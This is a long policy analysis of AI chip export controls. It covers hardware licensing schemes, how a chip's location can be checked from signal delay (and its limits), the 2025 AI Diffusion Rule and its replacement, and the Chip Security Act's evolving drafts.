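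Petrie and colleagues suggested making the FlexHEG design open source, so that buyers could examine it, and ensuring that no later rule could block certain kinds of work. They had originally wanted the device to judge compliance entirely on its own. By April 2025 they considered this "unlikely to be feasible", partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty. The later design therefore leaves enforcement optional.

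Several designers would also divide the power to issue licences. If a licence needs signatures from k of n governments, a thief has to steal k keys to forge one, but the chips stop if n − k + 1 governments refuse to sign. If three of five governments must sign, a thief needs three keys, and three refusals shut down the chips. If all five must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any one government can shut down every chip.

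Petrie and colleagues proposed requiring approval from either all or a majority of a group of governments. Unanimity makes sense for approving an unusually dangerous training run, but it would be a bad rule for routine licence renewals. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. This is easy to arrange for a command that switches chips off, but with expiring licences, enforcement means refusing to sign a renewal. If several parties must refuse before a licence is blocked, the group has to accept fewer signatures on each licence, which also makes forgery easier.

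### Would the limits cost sales?

Foreign customers may prefer a slower chip to one that another government can disable. That would reduce US companies' sales and help Chinese chipmakers. None of the main proposals measured how many customers would switch, so the size of the loss is unknown.

CNAS argued that the controls could have the opposite effect. If a chip could enforce the terms of its export licence, the US government might safely allow sales that it would otherwise ban. CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments", under which the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers access to certain markets if they built the required security features. That December, CNAS (2024) recommended exempting chips with an agreed set of features from new restrictions. The exemption would have given chipmakers a commercial reason to pay for developing those features.

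The US government didn't make that offer. When it opened case-by-case licensing for sales to China in January 2026, the conditions in the Federal Register included a limit on the chips' performance and proof that US customers had enough supply, but apparently not a usage limit built into the chip. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell the H200 in China without developing such a built-in limit, which removed much of the commercial incentive CNAS had hoped to create.

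### What governments did

Government support went mostly to studies. BIS asked for proposals in 2023, and ARIA paid for the FlexHEG reports. CNAS had recommended much more, including an executive order creating a working group to build controls into all export-controlled data-centre chips, and a public prize for finding flaws in existing hardware.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act came closest to requiring usage limits. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have the Commerce and Defense Departments assess additional controls, such as tamper protection or a way to reduce a chip's performance. If they judged these controls appropriate, the government could make them mandatory within two years. The bill treated usage limits as a possible second step, after checks on where the chips are.

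## 2024 to 2025: estimating a chip's location from signal delay

A location check is much less ambitious than a usage limit, because the chip keeps working wherever it is. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne looked for a way to tell whether an exported chip had ended up in a restricted country. They favoured timing how long a chip takes to answer a message, and thought manufacturers could probably add this soon with software alone.

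### Why satellite positioning suits data centres badly

A phone can find its position from GPS satellites to within about 3 metres in good conditions. AI chips sit in data centres, where walls, metal and radio interference can block the signals. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a chip's owner can broadcast false ones. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who built equipment to fake the signals for about $200.

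Internet addresses are also unreliable, since a virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer appear to be in another country. Europe's Galileo satellites offer an authenticated signal that is harder to fake. A later outline of how to build a delay-based system, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using Galileo to supplement the system near borders, but chip owners would have to install antennas.

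### From delay to distance

The delay method uses "landmarks", which are servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, as in ordinary attestation, and times how long the signed reply takes. The chip can't prepare its reply early because the number is unpredictable.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go there and back, so

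distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip that should be in Singapore answers a server there in 4 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond, the signal can travel at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is at most 400 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and only a reply in under 3 milliseconds would rule that out.

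If the owner had moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, a reply through fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds. Sending the traffic through another computer in Singapore wouldn't shorten the delay, because the message would still have to reach Shanghai and come back. When several landmarks time replies from the same chip, the chip must lie inside all of their circles.

### Slow replies and false alarms

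Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment queues messages, and the chip needs time to sign. The owner can also delay the reply on purpose. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of the circle, so delay makes the chip look farther away than it is. The owner can't make it look nearer, because the reply can't arrive before the signal has covered the distance.

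Brass and Aarne illustrated this with a landmark in Osaka. By their figures, a message from Tokyo, about 400 km away, took 4.665 milliseconds one way. That delay puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. Both cities are within that distance, so a regulator who saw the slower reply could not tell whether the chip was in China.

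The method can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. Any smuggled chips are among those the method can't place outside the country.

Many chips with honest owners could also fail the check. *AI compute governance*, a 2024 forum post, cites a 10-millisecond round trip between two Microsoft data-centre regions in South Korea. That delay shows only that a chip is within 1,000 km, a range that includes part of China. A server in Seoul, about 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea, would need a reply within 3.9 milliseconds to rule China out. Internet routes can also be very indirect. Brass and Aarne cite an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, about nine times as far away.

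Repeated measurements reduce errors from temporary congestion. The later outline suggests sending about 20 messages, using the fastest reply, and flagging a chip only if it looks suspicious for hours or days. If the delay comes from a long route, repetition doesn't help, and the operator needs a closer landmark or a rule that allows more delay for a given distance.

Landmarks can calibrate the conversion from delay to distance by timing messages to one another, which shows how far ordinary traffic travels in a given time. This shrinks the circles but gives up the physical guarantee, because an owner with a private fibre line could send signals faster than ordinary traffic and make a chip look nearer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimated that leasing a strand of fibre between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even the higher figure comes to $1.4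 million a year, about 3% of the price of 1,700 H100s.

The safest calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because a radio or laser link can be faster than fibre. The 4-millisecond reply in Singapore gives a limit of 600 km, which still rules out China. But after some experiments with real network delays, Brass and Aarne thought that chips at their reported locations might fail this stricter test more than half the time. More landmarks would reduce false alarms without making the test easier to cheat.

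### Keys, servers and silent chips

The method depends on the private key staying in the chip. If an owner copied the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. Known attacks on secure enclaves suggest that someone with physical access to an H100 might extract its key.

The manufacturer would also have to supply firmware and software for answering landmarks. Most AI chips can't communicate over a network by themselves, so the server's main processor has to pass the messages along. Under the later outline, this processor must only relay signed messages and never be able to copy the key or sign anything itself. The owner would have to let the traffic through the data centre's firewall. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the landmark can do the timing.

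North America, Western Europe and other regions far from restricted countries would probably need only a few landmarks each. In East Asia, one landmark might cover only a single city. Brass and Aarne expected to need several dozen worldwide at most, and estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure is about the price of 500 H100s.

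The landmarks also need protection. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift a computer's estimated position by about 700 km.

The regulator also needs a rule for chips that don't respond. Brass and Aarne suggested a time limit, after which the regulator can't rule out that the chip is in a restricted place. The rule has to treat these chips as possibly being in a restricted place, or a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping a chip off the internet. The regulator also needs a list of the chips that should respond, so Brass and Aarne recommended combining location checks with a chip registry. Owners would also have to report chips they resold or retired.

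Broken chips would also stop responding. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. This is far below the 5% failure rate that Fist and Grunewald assumed, so smugglers might have fewer chances to pass off diverted chips as broken. But the centre replaced only about five chips a year, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

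### What the demonstrations measured

Developers have tried the delay method on H100s, but the published accounts give little detail about how well it worked. Transformer reports a successful demonstration that used servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald describe an H100 prototype as "rudimentary". Neither account gives the accuracy or the number of chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in support of the bill, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km) but doesn't describe a test. The prototypes are decent evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but they don't show how often honest owners would fail it.

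There is better data for other Nvidia chips. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested chips that they rented from cloud providers. They timed connections from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices, to the machine that held each chip:

| Chip | Devices that responded | Result | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed data centre | 11 of 11 |
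| One V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The device nearest the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself places the chip within 79 km of that device. Alpay and Alpay discarded one device that reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong. In another run, the machine timed its own connections to 30 landmarks, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. That result was consistent with the true site, Sofia, but also with Reykjavik. The method therefore depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. The tests covered very few machines, and nobody was trying to cheat.

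Studies of ordinary computers have reached similar accuracy. The later outline cites location estimates accurate to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. The US figure comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a method designed to keep working when some participants are dishonest.

Some researchers want to identify a chip by small physical differences instead of a key that an owner might steal. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay measured how long different parts of a chip take to reach its memory, and found that the pattern barely changed during six hours under full load. The pattern also distinguished two chips perfectly, but they were different models, which are much easier to tell apart than two H100s.

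A fingerprint is also hard to combine with a delay check. A full timing sweep of a B200's memory took about 2.5 seconds, thousands of times longer than the 0.79-millisecond network reply. An owner might therefore be able to send the fast reply from one place and the fingerprint from another.

### Nvidia's own location software

On 10 December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story reprinted by Deccan Chronicle. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately but not yet released it. The software, later linked to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence product, was mainly meant to help data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips. It would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as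 precisely as other internet services do.

Customers would choose whether to install the software. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first, because they have stronger attestation features than chips of the H100's generation, and was looking at options for older chips. It also planned to publish the source code so that outsiders could examine it. Nvidia said its servers would only receive data and could not control or disable a chip.

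The software could help an honest company show that its chips are where they should be. It would do little against smugglers, who have no reason to install it. If only some customers install it, a chip that doesn't report its location isn't suspicious. To catch diversion, somebody would have to make the software compulsory and follow up on the chips that didn't report. The story mentions no arrangement for Nvidia to pass locations to BIS. Location software also can't show who is renting a chip over the internet.

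### Backdoors, privacy and isolated networks

Some critics see location checks as a step towards government backdoors. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal for encryption hardware that the government could unlock. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning after American calls for location verification.

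Supporters reply that a landmark receives only a signature and a time, and needs no access to the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the software could use the channels that chips already use for attestation. This answers the Clipper comparison fairly well, but the new software could still have bugs, and a foreign customer still has to trust that a later update won't do more. Publishing the code, as Nvidia planned, would help with both problems, though it may not satisfy the Chinese government.

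The privacy objection seems weaker, because the method gives only a rough location and the operators of large data centres usually can't keep their sites secret anyway. Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that reveals less. The device contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, works out its own position, and proves only that it is inside an allowed area. This version needs much better protection against tampering, because the regulator has to trust the device's own calculation.

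Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, so their chips can't respond to a landmark. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act would accept on-site audits or certifications instead. But smugglers would then have good reason to claim that their chips were offline, so isolated sites would need more inspections than connected ones.

Trade groups also objected that nobody had tested location checks at global scale. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. Ordinary servers should easily handle the traffic. If five landmarks each sent 20 messages a day to a million chips, the total would be about 1,160 messages a second worldwide.

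False alarms are a more serious difficulty. If 1% of a million chips that had not been smuggled failed the location check each day, the regulator would have 10,000 alarms a day, far more than BIS's few officials abroad could investigate individually. Chips in the same building share a network connection and would tend to fail together, so one enquiry might clear thousands of them. But nobody has published a false-alarm rate for a large number of AI chips, so the trade groups had a reasonable case for a trial. The lack of a published rate is a weaker reason to delay all use of the method, since a trial could begin in a few countries where smuggling is common.

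Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the method could take as little as six months. Scher and Thiergart expected it to take two to four years. They rated its feasibility as high but described its precision as relatively low.

### Comparison with inspections and shipment tracking

Avellar and Grunewald compared the delay method with other checks that they thought could be in place within about a year:

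| Check | Rated effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Works only once the chip is installed and online |
| Short-notice return of a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry and secure offices to receive chips |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment |
| Live video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | Owners can fake the video |
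| Shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Smugglers can forge them |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results. "High" means a check is hard to evade even for well-resourced groups with links to a government. That rating seems generous for signal delay, because such a group could lease private fibre or try to extract a key.

On-site inspections can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that they set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines already sent to China, and that one man posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. A dummy server could not have signed a landmark's random number. A smuggler might have claimed that the machines were switched off, but the inspectors would then have had a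 reason to ask for them to be turned on.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend signal delay for routine checks and video or site visits when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, and an inspector can make the video harder to fake by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

Tracking a shipment covers the period between the factory and the data centre, which the delay method misses. Companies have sometimes sent employees to watch over production and follow every crate to its destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but this is too expensive for millions of chips. An electronic tracker in the crate would be much cheaper, but a smuggler who finds it can leave it in a warehouse in Malaysia and send the chips on to China. Even an undisturbed tracker helps little once someone unpacks the chips,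 which may stay in use for years afterwards.

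## January to May 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could have. It required a licence to export the chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions and easier terms for buyers who accepted certain conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was cancelling the rule.

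### Three groups of countries and a limit on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they wouldn't pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough compute to train a leading model. The second group, China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, remained under the existing strict controls. All other countries, including Poland, India and Singapore, were in a middle group, and each had a fixed allowance of chips.

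BIS set the allowance in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-group country could have 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, so

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

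The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same rough figure. The other limits convert in the same way:

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country, with security assurances from its government | up to 1.58 billion | up to 100,000 |
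| One nationally approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One nationally approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Suppose a Polish company wanted 5,000 H100s. It could buy 1,700 a year under the small-order exemption, as long as it didn't buy them through a distributor. For the rest, the exporter would apply for a licence and attach a purchase order. BIS would normally approve the application until the licences for Poland added up to 50,000 chips, and refuse after that.

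BIS wanted the allowance to let these countries develop any model "short of the frontier". But a single cluster of 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The rule restricted exports of a model's weights if its training run exceeded that same size, unless the developer had published them. The allowance would therefore have kept a country behind the leading developers only if those developers moved on to much larger runs, as BIS expected.

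The small-order exemption was a bigger gap. BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards a country's allowance, so 30 companies that each bought 1,700 H100s could bring in 51,000 in a year without using any of the allowance. Each buyer had to certify that it was within its own limit, and BIS would receive the certificate within 30 days of the export. BIS could have noticed 30 new companies making similar orders, but it would still have needed to find out whether they were genuine.

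Large buyers could avoid the country limit by becoming approved data-centre operators. A company based in the first group could seek one approval for data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies from the middle group could seek a national approval, with a separate limit in each country. By 2027, one such operator could have had more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unapproved buyers there combined. BIS openly used the country limits to push companies towards approval, which came with security conditions.

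### What the rule borrowed from the unadopted proposals

For approved operators, the rule came fairly close to a register of large data centres. It required an operator with worldwide approval to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. The operator could place at most 25% of its computing power outside the first group of countries, and at most 7% in any one country there. A US operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A US operator with 400,000 H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 200,000 in the United States and could have placed at most 100,000 in the middle group, with no more than 28,000 in any one country. To enforce these limits, BIS would have needed to know how many chips the company and its subsidiaries had in each country.

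BIS planned to calculate each country's total from licences and purchase orders, and to stop counting chips that their owners had lost, scrapped, moved or resold. At the 5% failure rate that Fist and Grunewald assumed for AI chips, a country with 50,000 H100s could replace 2,500 a year without exceeding its allowance. BIS couldn't tell from the licence records whether those chips had failed or gone to China. A chip registry would instead follow individual chips after the sale.

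The security conditions also applied mainly to operators and their sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions checks on ownership, staff and the supply chain, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. A company could meet all of these with ordinary chips. A middle-group government could double its country's allowance by promising to protect the chips, which also required no new hardware.

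The rule also included a customer check, narrower than the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every foreign cloud customer. New guidance warned cloud companies to be careful when a customer from outside the first group trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. It said they should ask whether the customer meant to export the finished weights and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

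Country limits would have given sellers a commercial reason to prove where their chips were, which they mostly lack when a country can buy unlimited chips. An operator near its 7% limit in Malaysia might have needed to show that a new shipment was staying in Singapore. A government seeking a larger allowance would have had a stronger case if it could show that earlier chips hadn't left the country.

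However, the signal-delay method would have been poorly suited to enforcing country limits between neighbouring countries. Singapore is about 30 km from many of the data centres in southern Malaysia. To rule out a site 30 km away, a server would need a reply within 0.3 milliseconds, and the fastest reply in Alpay and Alpay's test of a B200 took 0.79 milliseconds. Operators would probably also have needed site inspections or records of individual chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced the month the rule was cancelled, proposed location checks without country limits.

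### The case for the rule and the case against it

BIS argued that controls on China alone were too easy to avoid, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. A worldwide licence requirement would let the agency see where chips were going and examine the risky sales. Slowing the spread of the largest clusters would also give governments time to understand each generation of models before the next one became widely available. Customers everywhere could still use American models over the internet. BIS expected only about 800 additional filings, but that count doesn't reflect the cost of meeting the security conditions or the value of lost sales.

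Nvidia, Oracle and several trade bodies opposed the rule. Its country limits would have capped a chipmaker's sales, while a cloud company would also have had to plan its data centres around the 7%, 25% and 50% limits. BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments, as export-control law allows. It accepted comments afterwards, but only until 15 May, the day companies were due to start complying.

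US partners and allies objected to the rule, as did industry, according to Morrison Foerster. The first group of countries left out 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, so companies in the same single market would have faced different rules for the same chips. Poland, a NATO member, would also have faced a limit on imports that did not apply to Germany.

Critics also feared that buyers would turn to other suppliers. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, describes the rule as "central-planning overreach" that drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States, but gives no figures for this. Chinese chipmakers would have struggled to fill the gap in the short term, since Khawam reports that they couldn't make enough advanced chips even for China. The critics' argument is stronger over five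 or ten years, because guaranteed foreign customers could help those chipmakers grow.

### The cancellation in May 2025

BIS gave two main reasons for cancelling the rule, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*: it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. On diplomacy, BIS complained that the rule gave dozens of countries "second-tier status", the research firm Kharon reports. Both reasons concern the rule's aims, and BIS did not argue that the reports or security measures were technically impossible.

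Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. One was the policy statement on chips used to train AI models for Chinese military or weapons programmes. Another advised companies on how to prevent diversion, and the third covered the use of advanced Chinese chips. None of them limited how many chips a country could buy. Kharon notes that companies would have to look for hidden Chinese ownership themselves and check customers' stated uses for the chips.

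BIS told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule but did not formally rescind it. Morrison Foerster writes that it was then unclear whether some parts still applied, particularly those that repeated older guidance. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese firms could have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed.

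### The replacement of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had promised a "more streamlined framework", and it sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog. The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the cancellation. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and restricted remote access by Chinese companies.

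BIS dropped the country limits, the controls on model weights and the approval scheme for data-centre operators. It kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and its authority over certain foreign-made chips wherever they are sold. It also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unusually high risk of diversion.

Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Gayed writes that monthly reporting began on 1 December. The exemption resembles the worldwide approval in the Diffusion Rule, since both give trusted companies easier access in return for information. But the new exemption depends only on where the company has its headquarters and whether the exporter reports, and it doesn't limit where the company puts its chips. A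 Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that a US competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could earn a larger allowance by promising to protect the chips. Countries that tolerate evasion may instead face import restrictions and further licence requirements under the new rule. This threat may work against a government that depends on trade with the United States, but someone must first discover the evasion.

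BIS is taking comments on the replacement until 19 January 2027, so it could still change. Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence.

### How far design and demand explain the failure

The rule's failure had very little to do with immature technology, because companies could have counted their chips, reported new sites and met the security standards without new hardware. Nobody knows whether the limits would have reduced chip diversion, because companies never had to comply with them.

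The change of administration clearly determined when the rule was withdrawn. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. This proved correct for China's access to chips but not for limits on other countries. Industry lobbying may have helped persuade the new administration, which also had its own reasons to want more exports.

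BIS made the rule easier to abandon by restricting well over a hundred countries to keep chips from a much smaller group. This gave friendly governments a reason to join the companies in opposing it. A rule with the same reporting and security conditions but no country limits would have had fewer opponents. It might also have attracted fewer applications for approval, since escaping the limits was the main benefit of approval.

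The Trump administration later brought back reports and licences for particular countries once it wanted to act against diversion, so weak demand seems the better of the two explanations for the loss of those parts of the Diffusion Rule in 2025. It also used a numerical limit in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, which capped shipments at half of each chip's US sales. Exporters also had to certify that their Chinese customers checked who was using the chips, which Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS thought would be hard to verify. Khawam puts the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about 18 times the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland.

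## May 2025 to December 2026: the Chip Security Act in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the US government to require some check on where exported AI chips end up. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The first text called for location verification of every controlled chip within 180 days. Later texts allowed a year and accepted audits. By 6 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but the Chip Security Act had not become law.

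### How much smuggling there is

In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. The estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand because nobody can count diverted chips directly, so CNAS relied on press reports and other indirect evidence. The low end would fill about one large cluster, by the measure Fist and Grunewald used in 2023.

Relatively few of their random inspections could have narrowed the range. If smugglers had taken 140,000 of ten million exported chips, 164 inspections would have given BIS a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If they had taken only 10,000, BIS would have needed about 2,300 inspections for the same chance. A few hundred inspections that found no missing chips would therefore have been good evidence against the central estimate.

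Prosecutors have found smuggling on a commercial scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that the owner and others exported or tried to export. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, less than 5% of CNAS's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. The dummy servers alleged in the 2026 Super Micro case are especially relevant to the Chip Security Act because the later versions of the bill accept inspections as a check.

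Chinese companies could also get permission to buy powerful chips legally. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved total is about six times CNAS's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024. Approved sales may not have been completed, however, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Location checks wouldn't affect licensed sales, so they matter most for newer chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell models, which Chinese companies can't get with a case-by-case licence.

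### What the first version required

The May 2025 text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification in every controlled AI chip, and in every computer containing one, before export or transfer abroad. The text left the method open, but it had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so the Secretary couldn't require a method that still needed years of research.

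Companies with export licences would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. This duty needs no new technology, but it is fairly weak by itself because a seller that never checks where its chips are is unlikely to learn that they have moved.

The third part was the study of tamper prevention and usage limits, which could have led to mandatory controls. The study would also have covered "workload verification", or checking what a chip is computing, so the original bill gave the government a possible route to training-run verification.

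### What the later versions gave up

A draft replacement text from the U.S. House of Representatives, dated 15 July 2025, made most of the important changes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, kept several of them and loosened the central requirement further.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
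| What the check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, certifications by US companies, signal delay or another reliable method | Several options, including audits and signal delay |
| Limits on the requirement | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" at enactment | The same | The same, and only "to the maximum extent practicable" |

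The longer deadline adds 185 days. If smugglers continued at CNAS's estimated 2024 rate, they would take about 71,000 more chips to China in that time. An earlier check wouldn't stop all of them, so the delay would account for fewer than 71,000. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but offers this only as an assumption. She also notes that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

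Accepting audits is a bigger change. If an auditor counts the chips at a site every six months, an owner who ships them to China the day after a count has almost six months before the next one. Daily signals from a server would reveal within days that the chips had stopped responding, although someone would still have to find out why. The committee text uses the word "periodic" without setting an interval, so annual audits might qualify.

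Audits have the practical advantage of working for offline data centres and for chips without suitable firmware. The July draft also changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a mechanism to say "secured by", so a guard or an inventory could count without any change to the chip. This largely answers the objection that the technology is too new, and it means the government could satisfy the law without ever using the delay method.

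The certification option in the July draft would mainly help large American cloud companies. A company with US headquarters could periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, as long as Commerce accepted that it had continuous and secure control of them. If an American company and a Malaysian company each ran 5,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur, the American company could submit a certificate, while the Malaysian company would need audits, signal checks or another approved method. That distinction is reasonable if smugglers mostly use small foreign intermediaries, but it does little to stop an employee of a trusted company from falsifying the inventory.

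The audits would also need staff. If the 25 enforcement officials BIS had abroad in July 2026 audited 1,000 sites twice a year, each would make 80 visits a year, on top of checks on every other kind of export. The July draft did not specify who should do the audits, so private auditors might be allowed to do them. A smuggler might find it easier to influence an auditor it pays than a government official.

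The July draft also narrowed the study of stronger controls. Its renumbered list suggests that the drafters removed the separate items on tamper prevention, workload verification and changes to stolen chips. The draft kept only a general power to study any method the Secretary considered appropriate, so a Secretary with no interest in workload verification could ignore it. In one clause, the drafters also replaced "requirements" for stronger mechanisms with "incentives", such as faster licences for chips that used them, although another clause still called for a requirement if the Secretary found a suitable mechanism.

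Other additions protected chipmakers directly. The draft said that nothing in it directed the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location hardware on the chip. It also exempted companies, such as TSMC, that only manufacture chips for others, and chips not marketed for AI data centres. But these clauses didn't clearly forbid the Secretary from using other legal powers to require a kill switch.

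The July draft also contained a potentially very large exception for foreign competition. The Secretary would compare American chips with foreign competitors every year and could extend US export controls to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If this failed to deal with the competition, the Secretary could waive any requirement of the act after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A waiver has some logic, since a location rule achieves little if buyers can get equally good chips without one. But the draft set no figure for how much competition would justify a waiver, so chipmakers could have argued for one as Chinese competitors gained sales.

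These changes made the bill's strength depend heavily on which of the accepted checks the Commerce Department would choose. The department could require daily signals and surprise inspections to catch smugglers, or accept a scheduled inventory if it was more concerned with sales.

### The arguments of supporters, chipmakers and China

The sponsors argued that location checks could make exports easier. According to the July draft's opening provisions, better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The Secretary would also recommend relaxing controls for chips that had approved mechanisms. CNAS had made a similar argument for on-chip controls. The argument is fairly persuasive for a country such as Malaysia, where the US government mainly worries that chips will be sent on to China. It is weaker for exports to China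 itself, because knowing a chip's location would do little to address US concerns there.

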